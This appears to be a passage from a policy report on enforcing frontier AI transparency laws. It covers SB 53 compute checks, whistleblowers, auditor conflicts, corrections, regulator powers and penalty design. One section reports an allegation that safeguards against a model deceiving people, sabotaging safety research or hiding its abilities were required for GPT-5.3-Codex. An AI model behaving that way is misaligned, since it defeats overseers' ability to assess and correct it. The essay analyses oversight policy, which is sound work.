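A regulator could use cloud providers' bills to check a developer's reported compute total without relying on the developer's own logs. Suppose Hazel reports a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the SB 53 threshold, but its cloud provider billed it for 96 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is enough time for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Hazel may have used the extra time for something else, but it would have to explain the difference. SB 53 doesn't require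 cloud providers to report the chip-hours they bill. Developers with their own data centers would need to keep equivalent records for inspection.

The easiest check is to compare a developer's reports over time. If it lists 40 tests in March and 12 in June, an official can ask why it listed 28 fewer. Officials could also compare the developer's reports to California with its reports to the EU, if the law let the two regulators exchange them.

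### Who can safely blow the whistle?

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a member of Hazel's safety team, but probably not an engineer who noticed false figures while working on something else. Late amendments also removed protection for contractors, who may run some of the tests, according to the California Legislature's analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes these changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

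An engineer who isn't covered by SB 53's own whistleblower protections can still report a violation of SB 53, because the act preserves employees' rights under California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. This matters because many dangers fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

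Covered employees have stronger protection in other ways. Wilson Sonsini notes that they can sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on each investigation.

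A reporting law should extend these protections to all employees, contractors and outside evaluators who have reasonable cause to believe that a report is false. The reasonable-cause test excludes wild guesses, which limits the mistaken complaints that companies may expect from people with little knowledge of safety. The EU's AI Office has come closer to this scope by opening a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

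### The first public test of SB 53

Outsiders can detect some violations by reading what a company publishes. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

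*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident in its compliance. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but had no definitive way to measure it.

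The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the framework did not seem ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine or official finding appears to have become public since.

SB 53's good-faith exception for misleading statements doesn't cover a failure to follow a framework, so OpenAI's good faith would not settle the case. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI's own framework required.

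The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating. If a developer rates its model lower, outsiders may see no conflict with the framework. They may also be reading an old framework, because SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change. A better rule would require developers to publish any change or clarification before releasing a model that depends on it. The regulator could also interpret unclear passages against the developer, which would make vague wording less useful.

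### Who chooses the auditor?

Under the White House accord, the companies promise outside audits but decide most of the details themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

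A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could judge controls it helped design, or accept a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these gaps.

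According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a yearly audit, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

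That ban can't sensibly cover the audit fee, since no firm could do the work unpaid. But the fee also creates a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from Hazel and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, writing it would cost the auditor about $5 million in expected fees. The auditor may still be honest, but it has a reason to accept Hazel's interpretation of a doubtful result.

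The regulator should therefore assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. At $2 million each, audits of a dozen developers would cost $24 million a year. Each auditor could serve a fixed three-year term, so Hazel couldn't dismiss one over a bad report. A second team could check the auditors by repeating part of a few randomly chosen audits.

A shortage of qualified auditors is the best argument for introducing mandatory audits slowly. An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to let the auditing industry grow, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. The state could start by requiring audits of one or two subjects, such as whether reports include every test, and add more as more firms qualify.

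Even a good yearly audit can soon be out of date. Desai describes a new service from two US organizations that combines an established type of controls examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. A frontier AI rule could similarly require a full audit each year and shorter checks after major changes.

### How corrections should work

The regulator should keep a dated public copy of every version of a transparency report, so that a correction doesn't erase the original. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep old versions online. Hazel could replace a false test score a week after launch, and later readers might never know what customers saw when they bought the model. If an old version contains dangerous details, the regulator can remove them and mark where they were.

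Each correction should give the reason for the change, the date the developer found the error and the name of the person who approved the change. Form 13F has had an optional field for the reason for a change since 2013, but Cao and colleagues found only 90 restatements that used it, with reasons such as "clerical error" and "data lost". A developer should have to explain how the error happened, and an official should be able to check the explanation against the logs.

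The regulator should review companies that frequently correct their reports. In the same study, seven hedge fund companies each filed more than 20 restatements, and one official could examine a group that small. The regulator should also check when corrections are filed. Suppose Hazel launches three models in a year and files eight corrections, six of them within a month after a launch. If corrections were equally likely at any time of year, the chance of at least six falling in those three months would be about 0.4%.

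This pattern would justify an audit, but it wouldn't prove deception, because a launch brings new readers who may find honest mistakes. Penalties should therefore depend on what the developer knew when it filed the original report, and a prompt correction of an innocent error should carry no fine. If every correction were punished, developers would leave more errors uncorrected.

### Do regulators have the staff and powers?

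California's Office of Emergency Services is large, but AI is a small part of its work. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists a proposed budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions for 2026–27. Most of the money goes to grants and disaster funding, and the staff's duties include running emergency communications and responding to disasters. These totals don't show how many people can judge whether an AI company's safety tests were sound.

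The team could be small. Auditing one in five quarterly reports from a dozen developers would mean about ten audits a year. At six weeks each, they would occupy one or two people, in addition to those who handle incidents and redactions. The difficulty is hiring people with the right skills. One person who worked on the report by Ziosi and others about putting SB 53 into practice has joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

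The office's limited powers are a greater weakness. SB 53 lets it receive and review reports, but gives it no authority to demand the underlying records, test a model or impose a fine. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. The state Department of Justice has 6,093 positions and can issue subpoenas, as it did to OpenAI, but a lawsuit is a slow way to check a quarterly report. The office needs authority to request logs and inspect a developer's systems without first proving that a report is false.

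The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, test models, impose fines and order corrective measures (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened a complaint tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

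Those powers are of little use if officials don't know where to look. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. Officials may still have time to investigate what they missed. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposed procedure with a five-year limit on fines. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. This would help with hidden test results, which may emerge only when an employee leaves.

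### Would heavy penalties make companies look less hard?

A company that fears a huge fine may decide not to search for its own violations. Suppose one of Hazel's past reports is false, the fine is $200 million and outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the error. Hazel's expected fine is $60 million if it doesn't investigate, but it pays the full $200 million if it investigates, finds the error and reports it. A larger fine would increase the amount Hazel saves by not investigating.

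Reduced penalties for prompt self-reporting can reverse this incentive. With a 90% discount, Hazel would pay $20 million if it came forward, less than the $60 million it should expect to pay if it stayed silent. The discount has to be larger than the chance of escaping detection, which is 70% here. If better checks raised the chance of detection to 53%, a discount of just over 47% would be enough.

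A generous discount could also reward a planned delay. Hazel could hide a finding for a month, gain $50 million, confess and pay $20 million. To prevent this, the discount should apply only if the company reports within, say, ten days of any employee learning of the error, and before an official or journalist asks. The company should also have to give up whatever it gained from the delay.

Discounts won't help if a company avoids creating evidence in the first place. This is a serious concern because tougher enforcement often reduces testing in Dahm and colleagues' model. Requiring minimum tests and regular log searches would limit the problem if companies faced a separate penalty for skipping them. Officials can prove that a required test is missing without proving what it would have found.

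The largest penalties should apply to false statements, missing reports and breaches of duties that the law sets for every developer. If a developer breaks a promise in its safety framework that goes beyond those duties, a smaller fine and a public finding would be enough. This would give developers less reason to weaken their frameworks to avoid fines.
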